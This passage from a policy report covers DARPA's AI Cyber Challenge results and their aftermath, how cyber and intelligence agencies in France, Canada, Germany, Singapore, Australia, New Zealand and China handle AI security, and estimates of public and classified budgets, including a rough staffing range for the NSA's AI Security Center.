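The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted, and the count has changed several times. DARPA reported 18, with 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics then reproduced 27 candidate issues, but some did not matter for security. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, tell users to expect any kind of error, so an input that only causes an error is not a security flaw.

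DARPA misleadingly compared its best-known figure, an average cost of about $152 per task, with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a single flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that $152 was the cost of each successful submission of any kind, including a verdict on someone else's bug report. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 for each planted flaw it found, including patching. That is about 16 times as much, though probably still cheaper than paying specialists, and it excludes the two years that dozens of people spent building the system.

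### After the competition

All seven finalists published their code, but more than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the systems "largely unusable" outside the original teams. The code was written for the competition's cloud setup, which the organizers had shut down. Atlantis, one of the systems, needed more than 20 cloud machines. "Largely unusable" is a little harsh, since some teams had released simpler versions, including one from Trail of Bits that runs on a laptop.

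Chin's team, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, built a common platform that runs such systems on an ordinary machine. They moved Atlantis to it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 projects. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, took in the platform. By then Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). The Fuzzing Brain team had found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36.

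DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real-world software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. The money also paid for work with the maintainers, who have to understand and accept a fix before it protects users.

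The companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which now sells its system, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" such organizations. Some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others were interested but could not get permission. DARPA's best result in this area was a project in which Trail of Bits and the US health department looked for flaws in medical devices. Device software usually comes as machine code, which language models handle poorly, so the team had to build a new system, and the health department in effect benefited more from the team's experience than from the tool DARPA had paid for.

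### How general models compare

In their laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic. Using a model from early 2025, it correctly fixed 33 of the 63. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes a repeat of the test in February 2026 with newer agents, none adapted to the task. The best fixed about 45, slightly more than all seven finalists had patched combined.

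The comparison favors the agents, because they started with an input that triggered each flaw. The finalists had to find the flaws themselves, on a deadline and with up to eight tasks at once. Still, within a year people could buy much of the patching skill that DARPA had spent two years encouraging.

Even for the best of the newer agents, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by enlarging a block of memory when the error was in the calculation of its size. Only people reading the patches caught these mistakes. Review is already a burden for maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool included in the final, ended their reward scheme for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed them.

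The former finalists were not very impressed by Mythos. Tyler Nighswander of Theori said that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now." Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 or more running Claude on a large program and learn little. Both work for firms with competing tools, and neither cited a direct comparison.

They had a better argument about access. In May 2026 only around 40 organizations could use Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), whereas anyone could download the finalists' code. This advantage did not last, and by June some skeptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos on a range of hacking tests (Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The two models that broke into the UK AISI's Zero Energy network were GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra,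 both general-purpose OpenAI models (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

The parts of the finalists' systems that confirm a flaw, test a fix and discard duplicates are probably the most durable, because a developer can replace the language model with a newer one and keep the rest. Strong models still need this kind of support. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users of Mythos and its OpenAI equivalent found they might need considerable human expertise to get good results.

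### Earlier DARPA programs

The forerunner of the AI Cyber Challenge was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016 and in which machines attacked and defended programs without human help. The winner was Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure (DARPA, 2016). The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest, so the result showed that the idea could work but did little to protect real software. Nighswander was on the winning team, and nine years later he helped Theori finish third in the AI Cyber Challenge.

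DARPA has also paid for research on protecting AI itself. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program on inputs designed to fool an AI system, such as a printed pattern that makes image-recognition software misidentify an object. GARD's contractors published Armory, a tool that lets researchers run the same attacks against different defenses, and a set of more than 1,000 photographs of such patterns in real scenes. Before this, researchers often tested a defense only against attacks they had chosen themselves, which made it hard to tell whether the defense was good or just happened to stop those attacks. Much of the work concerned image recognition, so it helps less with today's chatbots and agents.

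A more recent program, SABER, is closer to the work of the NSA's AI Security Center. SABER aims to build a red team that can attack the AI in battlefield systems and report how well that AI withstands the attacks.

### What the government keeps

In two years, for about $30 million in prizes, DARPA got seven working systems and persuaded many experts that language models were useful for security. According to Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA office responsible, competitors initially expected older techniques to win. A new institute would have spent much of those two years hiring. DARPA could also use people whom the government would struggle to employ, including researchers at South Korean universities, because the work was open and nobody needed a clearance. If every team had failed, the agency could have stopped paying them without having to close an institute.

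Publishing the code spread the benefit well beyond the government, but attackers can download it too. Zhang's team argued that the systems help defenders more because they repair flaws as well as finding them. This is only partly convincing, since an attacker can use them just to find flaws. The case for publishing is stronger now that attackers can buy general models with similar skills, because withholding the code would no longer achieve much.

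Most of the people who learned from the competition work for universities and companies. Nighswander's return shows that contests can keep a community of experts together for a decade. But the government has to pay these experts again whenever it needs them, and they can refuse.

The government might also have kept some skill at buying these systems, since an official who has watched seven of them fail in different ways should be better at judging a contractor's promises. However, DARPA's program managers leave after a few years, and the written record has gaps. The logs were mainly for monitoring and scoring the systems as they ran, so even the organizers could not say for certain why some of them stopped working. The competition also did not measure how much each technique contributed. The government therefore has only partial evidence about which methods to fund next.

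The 63 planted flaws are useful because CAISI or the NSA could test new models on them. They will become less useful as the organizers publish them, since future models may learn the answers in training.

DARPA gained nothing comparable to pre-release access. The companies gave the teams credits and higher usage limits, as they might for a valued customer. The competition's rules did not require developers to show the government unreleased models, and DARPA had no authority over how companies release their models. The intelligence agencies, not DARPA, tested Mythos on classified networks.

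Research funding works best when a permanent organization is ready to take over the results. CISA would have been a natural choice to take over the AI Cyber Challenge's shared tools, since it already helps infrastructure companies defend themselves, but they went to OpenSSF. A government office that wants to run them will therefore probably have to hire or contract people who know how they work.

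## How cyber and intelligence agencies in other countries take part

Few other governments could pay for a contest on DARPA's scale, and most have built their AI expertise from existing bodies. In France, the prime minister's defense staff helps run the national AI institute. In Canada, Germany and Singapore, a security agency works alongside a separate civilian institute. In New Zealand and Australia, the security agencies' main public role is to advise other organizations.

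| Country | Cyber agency | Where it sits | Part of an intelligence agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | ANSSI | The prime minister's defense secretariat | No |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment | Yes |
| Germany | BSI | Interior ministry | No |
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency | Prime Minister's Office | No |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate | Yes |
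| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre | Government Communications Security Bureau | Yes |

### France: the defense secretariat helps run the institute

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. According to Indiplomacy, its two leaders are the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which serves the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which promotes French industry. Four existing organizations do the technical work (LNE, 2025): ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, which does research in computer science; PEReN, a government team that advises on regulating digital services; and LNE, the national testing laboratory. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, so the SGDSN both helps lead the institute and takes part in its technical work.

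INESIA has no legal personality. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, the government created no new organization and wanted the four members to follow a common strategy. Such a body normally cannot hire people or sign contracts in its own name. If a developer wanted INESIA to test an unreleased model, a ministry or one of the members would probably have to sign the agreement and supply the staff.

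This saved France the time needed to recruit a new team. LNE had been testing AI systems, from language software to robots, for more than 15 years and had completed over 1,500 evaluations. But INESIA has been slow to publish. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported that it issued its first publications on 7 December 2026, 22 months after its launch. By contrast, the UK AISI released Inspect, its free testing software, within about six months of becoming permanent. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*, a comparison of European access to that model, judged that INESIA's scope was not comparable to the British institute's.

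More money is now coming through the members. In autumn 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research program on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). That is somewhat less than Britain has announced for LASR, and it funds research into test methods, which may take years to reach the people who test models.

Unlike its British and American counterparts, ANSSI does not hack foreign targets. The French government created it in 2009 as a defensive agency and gave that job to others. Its head, Vincent Strubel, defended this choice before a parliamentary committee in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel*, 2026). He thought the agency had succeeded partly because it is not an intelligence service, which keeps roles clear and preserves trust.

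A developer that worries about GCHQ seeing the models it gives the UK AISI would have less reason to worry about ANSSI, but ANSSI is not completely separate from the intelligence services. It meets the foreign and domestic services, the military's cyber command and the arms procurement agency in a group called C4, which pools expertise and compares analyses. The SGDSN chairs C4 and also co-leads INESIA, so French officials could quite easily pass a finding about a model to the intelligence services. A developer that wanted to prevent this would need a written promise.

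The agency's capacity is also limited to about 50 security audits a year, according to Strubel. France has about 300 operators of vital services, such as power companies, and thousands of government and industry systems. Auditing just one system at each operator would take ANSSI about six years. Since 2014 it has approved private auditors to do more of this work.

In August 2026, La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* reported that ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess products containing AI and was seeking a contractor to give a second opinion on its planned evaluation method. Having outsiders check a test method before using it widely is good practice, and is harder for an agency that classifies its methods. The search for a contractor also suggests that ANSSI, after 17 years of cybersecurity work, did not think its existing expertise was enough for AI. Strubel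 told the committee that AI systems don't yet come with the security guarantees of ordinary software, and that if everyone quickly adopts the same few models, one weakness could affect them all.

The clearest product of this expertise is an opinion on encryption that ANSSI published on 4 December 2026, days after Anthropic released its theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. ANSSI explained that the attack would need more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a quantum computer. For comparison, it estimated that the universe contains about 2<sup>256</sup> electrons. The attack needs far more operations than those already known, so it does not weaken the standards in practice, but its new approach could lead to better attacks.

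ANSSI then said organizations should use "hybrid" encryption, which combines an older, well-tested method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. It also said they should build systems whose encryption they can replace later, and move all sensitive systems to post-quantum methods by the end of 2030. ANSSI can partly enforce this because it certifies security products. From 2027 it will require the most critical products to address the quantum threat before it approves them, and from 2028 the rest.

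ANSSI's opinion named the affected standards, cited the research and gave reasons, information that American readers had found hard to get from their own government that week. ANSSI had an easier task than the NSA because it was mainly discussing public papers, while the NSA was also protecting unpublished findings. ANSSI also urged academics to keep studying the security of post-quantum methods, in line with Goldwasser's argument for continuing cryptographic research.

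The French defense ministry has its own AI agency, AMIAD, whose main job is to put AI to use. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) describes work on a command system called Arcadia, a robotic unit called Pendragon, and a partnership with the French developer Mistral. The ministry uses Mistral's models for tasks such as drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions. AMIAD was aiming for 300 staff by the end of 2026, according to AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence personnel. France's evaluation institute still relies on staff borrowed from its members.

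On 14 October 2026, President Macron devoted an entire meeting of the defense council to AI. The council normally deals with matters such as nuclear weapons and intelligence. But Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, pointed out that French companies' new security duties depended on a cybersecurity law that the full National Assembly had still not debated, almost two years after the EU's deadline. The law would let the state impose administrative penalties, which are faster than the criminal cases ANSSI can refer to a judge today. Until it passes, ANSSI can advise most companies but can do little if they ignore its advice.

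### Canada, Germany and Singapore: agencies beside civilian institutes

Canada separates AI safety from cyber defense more sharply. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 in the government's innovation department, with C$50 million over five years, and much of its work is funding research. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security handles cyber defense. It is part of the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency, which answers to the defense minister.

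The centre has assessed AI threats and given advice on AI. In March 2025 it published an assessment of threats to Canadian elections that covered hostile states' use of AI. It also helped write the NSA's 2024 guidance on running AI systems securely. A civilian institute could study how convincing a model's fake news is, but it would need intelligence to identify a foreign government spreading it.

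The drawback is that no single Canadian body has complete information about a dangerous model. If the civilian institute found that a new model could break into company networks, it could describe the ability, but the centre would have to say whether attackers were already using it and warn the likely victims. In Britain, the NCSC did this within a day or so of the UK AISI's Zero Energy results. Canada's institutions could work the same way, but they have no equally well-known public example of doing so.

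Germany came to this arrangement later. Its AI safety institute, DE-AISI, agreed in 2026 to cooperate with INESIA and both countries' ministries, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. The institute is too new to judge. The federal cyber office, the BSI, is much older and had already worked with France's ANSSI. In October 2024 the two agencies published advice on AI coding assistants, which can leak a company's code or suggest insecure code.

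Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has been part of the Prime Minister's Office since 2015. In October 2024 it published guidelines for securing AI systems, along with a practical companion guide. The country's AI safety institute, which studies how to test models, is at a university. The agency advises a bank, for example, on protecting its chatbot from tampering, while the university researchers study whether the chatbot behaves well without tampering. This division is sensible for a small country, but AI agents are making it harder to maintain, because an agent that breaks into a system without being told to is a problem for both.

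### New Zealand and Australia: mainly advice

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau, the country's signals intelligence agency. According to the centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), its frontier AI program includes using frontier models, working with the companies that provide them, talking to vendors who have tested them, and publishing advice for businesses and government. The centre also works with the agencies running the government's digital plans so that projects include security from the start.

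The centre did not specify what "accessing" the models involves. Its analysts might pay for the same service as any other customer, or a developer might let them try a model early. Only early access would give New Zealand time to prepare before attackers get the model. Ordinary access is still useful, because an analyst can use a model to look for flaws in a program that many New Zealand hospitals use, and then tell the hospitals what to fix.

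Australia produces more of this advice. The Australian Signals Directorate, which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, led work on the April 2026 guidance on AI agents, which the NSA and others joined. The government announced a civilian AI institute in November 2025, so the directorate may work alongside it, much as Canada's agency works alongside Canada's institute.

Advising on AI is the easiest capacity for a state to build, because it takes a modest number of skilled people and no special legal powers, and an agency can adapt much of the advice from its partners. But the advice depends on someone else finding out what the models can do.

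### China: mandatory tests, mostly of content

China's cyber regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has a power that the other agencies lack. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and register with the CAC if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The CAC issued the rules with other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

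A technical standard from February 2024 requires a company to write at least 2,000 test questions and check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also decline at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Officials also put their own questions to models before approving them.

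The first danger on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values," such as calls to overthrow the political system. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial wrongdoing. A model that is very good at hacking could therefore pass. The American program, by contrast, is voluntary, and its threshold concerns only hacking.

Outsiders can read these rules and see which services the CAC has registered, but they can't see the models' scores or how officials handle borderline cases. They can see much less of what China's intelligence services do with frontier models. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA and its partners accused Chinese companies of copying American models, but that isn't evidence of how the Chinese state tests AI. Outsiders can download and examine the strongest open-weight Chinese models, so foreign governments probably know more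 about what those models can do than about what Chinese officials found when they tested them.

### Working together

Agencies cooperate most visibly by co-signing guidance. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, ANSSI released *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach* with 19 foreign partners and five French ones, including Inria and the defense ministry's AMIAD. Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* lists Canada, Singapore, Germany, Italy, Norway, Britain and Estonia among the signers. The guide warns about data tampering, weaknesses in suppliers' components, and attackers using an AI system to reach everything connected to it.

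A small agency gains a lot from a document like this for little effort. Estonia can give its companies advice that specialists in several larger countries have checked, and an international supplier is more likely to follow one shared text than 19 slightly different ones. But everyone has to agree on the text, so joint guidance tends to stay general.

ANSSI also used the summit to run a cyber crisis exercise involving AI systems (ANSSI, 2025). It held the exercise at Campus Cyber, a site near Paris shared by companies and public bodies, and then published a kit so that others could run it themselves. A hospital or bank that uses the kit will learn things it would not learn from reading guidance, such as whether anyone on duty knows how to disconnect the AI system.

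The Five Eyes cooperate more closely because they have shared secret intelligence for decades. Their cyber security agencies' joint statement of 22 June 2026, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, has six signatories. Five lead the cyber defense work of a signals intelligence agency. The sixth is from the United States' CISA, which has no spying arm.

The signatories predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations within months. They told company leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace equipment that no longer gets updates, restrict who can reach critical systems, and practice for a breach. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies acknowledged that these steps "are not new, but are now urgent." They named no model and gave no test results, so company boards had to take the prediction on trust. That autumn, the NCSC reported a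 marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which supported the prediction.

The allied agencies also urged defenders to use AI, but ten days earlier, American export controls on foreign users had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Joining the warning did not guarantee allies access to the best tools.

Civilian institutes have their own international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They mainly share methods for evaluating models. For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see how differences in method changed the results. This work is easier to do publicly because anyone can repeat the tests and find mistakes.

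New Zealand is in the Five Eyes but was not a founding member of the civilian network of AI safety institutes. France, Japan and Kenya were founding members but are not in the Five Eyes. The groups a country belongs to therefore affect what information it gets. New Zealand is better placed to hear about an attack under way, while Kenya is better placed to learn how to test a model in Kenyan languages.

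### What a country gains by borrowing tests

A small country can avoid most of the cost of frontier testing by using a larger partner's results. In May 2026, when few people outside the United States could try Mythos, Campus Cyber (2026) relied on the UK AISI's tests to explain the model to French organizations while it waited for an independent European check. This was possible because the UK AISI publishes its findings. If GCHQ had run the tests and classified the results, French companies would have learned much less.

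Agencies that borrow from other countries' work can also reuse the testing methods. A team of five in a small country could download the UK AISI's free software and run a published test on a model its government plans to buy. The team might find that the model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in the local language, which British testers may never have tried.

But the borrower does not choose the subject or the timing. Even the European Union had to wait for access to Mythos. In June, Lemoine, a member of the French parliament, noted in a question to the government, *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, that nearly all the organizations with access were American. Anthropic was still negotiating access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *L'agence de cybersécurité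 européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, reports that this followed late access and a technical incident. The EU has relied more on imposing legal duties on developers than on building its own testing teams, so it was regulating these models before it had much experience with them.

Borrowing also doesn't work for one important use of a strong model, searching a country's own networks for flaws. The NSA could use Mythos to search American classified systems, but if France did the same, a foreign company subject to American law might learn where French defenses were weak. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told a parliamentary inquiry that Mythos should not scan the French army's code because the dependence would be almost impossible to reverse, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. He also claimed that Mistral's models could find the same flaws,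 but he has a competing product to sell and the claim needs testing. June's export controls make his worry about dependence harder to dismiss.

The French AI and Digital Council (CIANum), a government advisory body, treated the controls as a "wake-up call" for Europe in its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Its *AI and Cybersecurity* proposed building a European network of public and private model testers around INESIA. Smaller European countries could then borrow testing capacity from a neighbor instead of from Britain or the United States, but INESIA would first need more capacity to lend. The network would also still need American companies to provide their models, because European testers can measure a closed model only while they are allowed to use it.

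## Budgets and staff, and how to estimate the classified ones

How much testing a government can do for itself or for a neighboring country depends heavily on its money and staff. Civilian institutes publish their budgets in some detail, but intelligence agencies publish little beyond a yearly total, so comparing the two means setting exact figures beside guesses.

### The public budgets

CAISI's funding depends on yearly decisions by Congress. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. Of that, "up to" $10 million could go to CAISI, so CAISI could receive less than $10 million.

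Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Of that, $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies replace old computer systems.

The government gave the UK AISI £240 million for four years in the 2025 Spending Review. The science department (DSIT, 2025) lists £60 million for each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the £240 million alongside other digital funding for "the next three years," and the review set day-to-day budgets only up to 2028/29, but the institute's money comes from the research budget, which runs a year longer. For 2025/26, DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* gives £69 million.

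| Body | Public figure | Period | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Federal Budget IQ |
| UK AISI | £69 million | 2025/26 | £69 million | DSIT |
| UK AISI | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | DSIT |
| LASR | £8.22 million, then a promised £7 million | From November 2024 | Unclear | UK government |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (prizes only) | About $30 million | 2023 to 2025 | About $15 million | DARPA |
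| DARPA as a whole | More than $4 billion | Each year | More than $4 billion | DARPA |

At $1.33 to the pound, the UK AISI's £60 million a year is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's $10 million. ABC News gives the same ratio. Transformer gives "almost six," apparently because it compared the institute's larger 2025/26 budget with CAISI's $15 million. Both ratios are defensible. Dividing the £240 million by three years would wrongly give a ratio of nearly 11.

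The two budgets cover slightly different things. The British figure includes grants to outside researchers, but probably not the institute's priority use of public computers. The American figure leaves out the time of experts whom other agencies lend to CAISI. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole eightfold gap.

The British yearly budget falls by 13% from 2025/26 to 2026/27 and then stays at £60 million. With inflation at 2%, £60 million would buy about 6% less in the last of those years than in the first. DSIT says the funding is enough to maintain current operations, and it can move money between programs if its priorities change.

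In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asked Congress for another $16 million for CAISI, which would bring its budget to $27 million. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, and AI was the only NIST program for which it sought more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's new total as $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment in the increase. At $27 million, CAISI's budget would still be only a third of its British counterpart's.

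In June 2026, the House Science Committee also advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorization permits spending but does not provide the money. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the committee from authorizing more than $20 million, although an earlier draft of a broader AI bill had proposed $100 million. In November, ABC News still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

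LASR and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge are small compared with the UK AISI. All the money the government has announced for LASR since 2024 equals about a quarter of the institute's budget for one year. The challenge's prizes cost more per year than CAISI received, even without the cost of running the competition.

### What the intelligence budgets hide

The United States divides intelligence spending between two programs, and the NSA receives money from both. The National Intelligence Program pays for work that serves the whole government, and the Military Intelligence Program pays for work that mainly serves the armed forces.

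After investigating the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 9/11 Commission recommended declassifying the intelligence budget. Congress adopted part of the recommendation in 2007, requiring the Director of National Intelligence to disclose the national program's total within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The director's office, ODNI, has also published the amount requested since 2011. No law requires disclosure of the military total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but defense secretaries have released figures going back to 2007.

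Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The administration requested $81.9 billion for fiscal 2026 and the same amount for fiscal 2027, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

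The Military Intelligence Program received $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War requested $50 billion for fiscal 2027, up from a request of $33.6 billion the year before, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. The $16.4 billion increase is about 200 times the UK AISI's yearly budget, and the department has not disclosed whether any of it is for AI.

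Below these totals, nearly everything is classified. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the detailed amounts in a "Classified Schedule of Authorizations." The Congressional Budget Office does not publish cost estimates for classified programs, according to an ExecutiveGov report on an earlier intelligence bill.

The funding for the NSA's testing under Executive Order 14409 is also unclear because, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, the order relies on money Congress had already provided. The NSA could be taking staff and computers from other work to run the tests, and nobody outside the agency would know what it had given up.

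The public has seen details of this budget once in recent history, in August 2013, when The Washington Post published parts of the fiscal 2013 request leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The request was $52.6 billion, including $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for the NSA. The CIA's share was far larger than outsiders had estimated, and many had assumed that the NSA was the bigger agency. If well-informed people could get the order of the two largest budgets wrong, they can easily misjudge the size of one small center.

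The leaked 2013 budget is now too old to be of much help. The NSA received about a fifth of the national intelligence program that year. The same share of the $73.3 billion program in 2025 would be about $15 billion, but the share may have changed a lot in 12 years.

Britain publishes one combined figure, the Single Intelligence Account, for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It comes to several billion pounds a year and includes the NCSC's work on AI. LASR's budget is public only because its money came from a different fund. The £15 million announced for LASR excludes the time GCHQ and NCSC staff spend on it, so the government's real contribution is larger.

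The NSA's staff numbers are classified as well. Defense One's *NSA has 2,000 fewer people now, meeting Trump-admin goal* explains that officials do this to hide American capabilities from adversaries. But a fact sheet from the state of Maryland, where the NSA is based, put the workforce at 39,000 in 2024, before the agency's 2025 staff cuts. It is unclear whether Maryland counted contractors and military personnel.

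### Indirect measures

Outsiders have seven main kinds of evidence about a secret unit's size.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | The skills a unit wants, and whether it is growing | One advert may cover many posts, and transfers within an agency need no advert |
| Contracts | Suppliers, tools and a maximum price | Actual spending may fall far below the maximum, and classified contracts don't appear |
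| Published papers | Research topics | The number depends on what officials clear for release |
| Conference authors | The names of some specialists | Authors may give only a parent department as their employer |
| Unclassified budget documents | Exact sums, posts and salaries | One sum may cover several units, and agencies may spend it in a later year |
| Testimony | Priorities and occasional figures | Officials round their numbers and have budgets to defend |
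| Computing purchases | Roughly how much testing a unit could run on its own machines | Units share machines, and a test on a developer's servers requires no purchase |

These problems arise even when budgets are public. NIST's fiscal 2027 budget submission lists every new post planned for CAISI by title, grade and salary. The posts include five AI research scientists, five evaluations scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking, most of them on $143,913 or $169,279 a year. NIST planned 34 posts but expected only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, because hiring takes time. Counting 34 job adverts as 34 new staff would therefore overestimate first-year staffing by more than a third.

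Spending also lags behind appropriations. Congress gave NIST's AI program $51 million for fiscal 2025, but the program committed only $38 million that year. It planned to commit $70 million in fiscal 2026, although its new appropriation was only $56 million. Judged by commitments alone, the program would appear to nearly double in a year.

DSIT recorded no research spending by the UK AISI in 2024/25, explaining that the institute was established at the start of 2025/26. But the institute had existed since November 2023, so the department must have recorded the earlier spending under another heading.

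Job adverts can be good evidence of a unit's hiring rules while giving little indication of its size. The careers page of CAISSI (formerly CAISI) describes small teams in Washington and San Francisco and lists US citizenship as a requirement. That is much the same hiring restriction as at an agency that needs cleared staff. But a "small team" could have three people or 15.

Combining several measures is of limited help because a change in secrecy can affect them all at once. If the NSA became more secretive, it would probably publish fewer papers, send fewer people to conferences and move more contracts out of public view. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that its AI Security Center was shrinking. The measures are better for tracking one unit over time, as long as its publication rules stay the same, than for comparing a secret unit with an open one.

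### A rough estimate for the AI Security Center

The NSA has not announced the AISC's budget or staff size. The estimate below, for late 2026, lists its assumptions so that readers can replace the ones they disagree with. Its unit costs come from NIST's plan for CAISI, and most of the staff numbers are guesses.

The low case assumes that the center does little more than the work the public can see:

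1. The AISC has put its name to four guidance documents in the three years since its launch. If each took four people six months, that is eight years of work in total, or about three people working full time.
2. Five people handle relations with AI companies and other agencies.
3. Four people manage and support the rest.
4. Each person costs $203,000 a year, which is what NIST expects to pay in salary and benefits for each full-time equivalent at CAISI. The center buys no computing power of its own.

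This gives 12 people and a budget of about $2.4 million.

The high case assumes that the center also does most of the AI work that President Trump gave the NSA in June 2026:

1. One hundred people test models. That is roughly the UK AISI's whole technical staff, although the British institute covers many more kinds of risk.
2. Ten people work with each of five developers on red-teaming and security, making 50.
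3. Thirty people track foreign attempts to steal or misuse AI models.
4. Twenty people write guidance, handle relations with outsiders and manage the center.
5. Each person costs $642,000 a year. This is NIST's requested $16 million increase for CAISI divided by 25 full-time equivalents, and it includes computing, equipment and contracts as well as pay.

This gives 200 people and a budget of about $128 million.

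The high staff estimate is about 17 times the low one, and the high cost estimate is more than 50 times the low one. The AISC's budget could be a quarter of CAISI's or considerably larger than the UK AISI's. The range is therefore too wide to show whether security units or civilian institutes have more money for AI.

Neither end is a strict limit, since the NSA could count contractors or borrowed staff in several ways. The true number is probably well inside the range. Twelve people would struggle to run partnerships with several developers and keep publishing guidance. Two hundred would mean the NSA had built a team larger than the UK AISI's technical team without attracting much notice, while losing staff overall.

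The most important assumption is where the testers work. Half of the staff in the high case test models, but the NSA's director can assign that work to any part of the agency, including the groups that already look for software flaws. If the NSA disclosed only whether the AISC runs the tests, outsiders could rule out much of the range.

Applying the same unit costs to CAISI, whose budget is public, helps check the method. NIST counts $11 million as the center's existing base, which would pay for 17 people at $642,000 each or 54 at $203,000 each. Transformer reports that the UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which fits a few dozen people at CAISI. The method therefore gives a reasonable answer, but the range is threefold even when the budget is known, and for the AISC an outsider also has to guess the budget.

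### Why the NSA's total size is a poor guide

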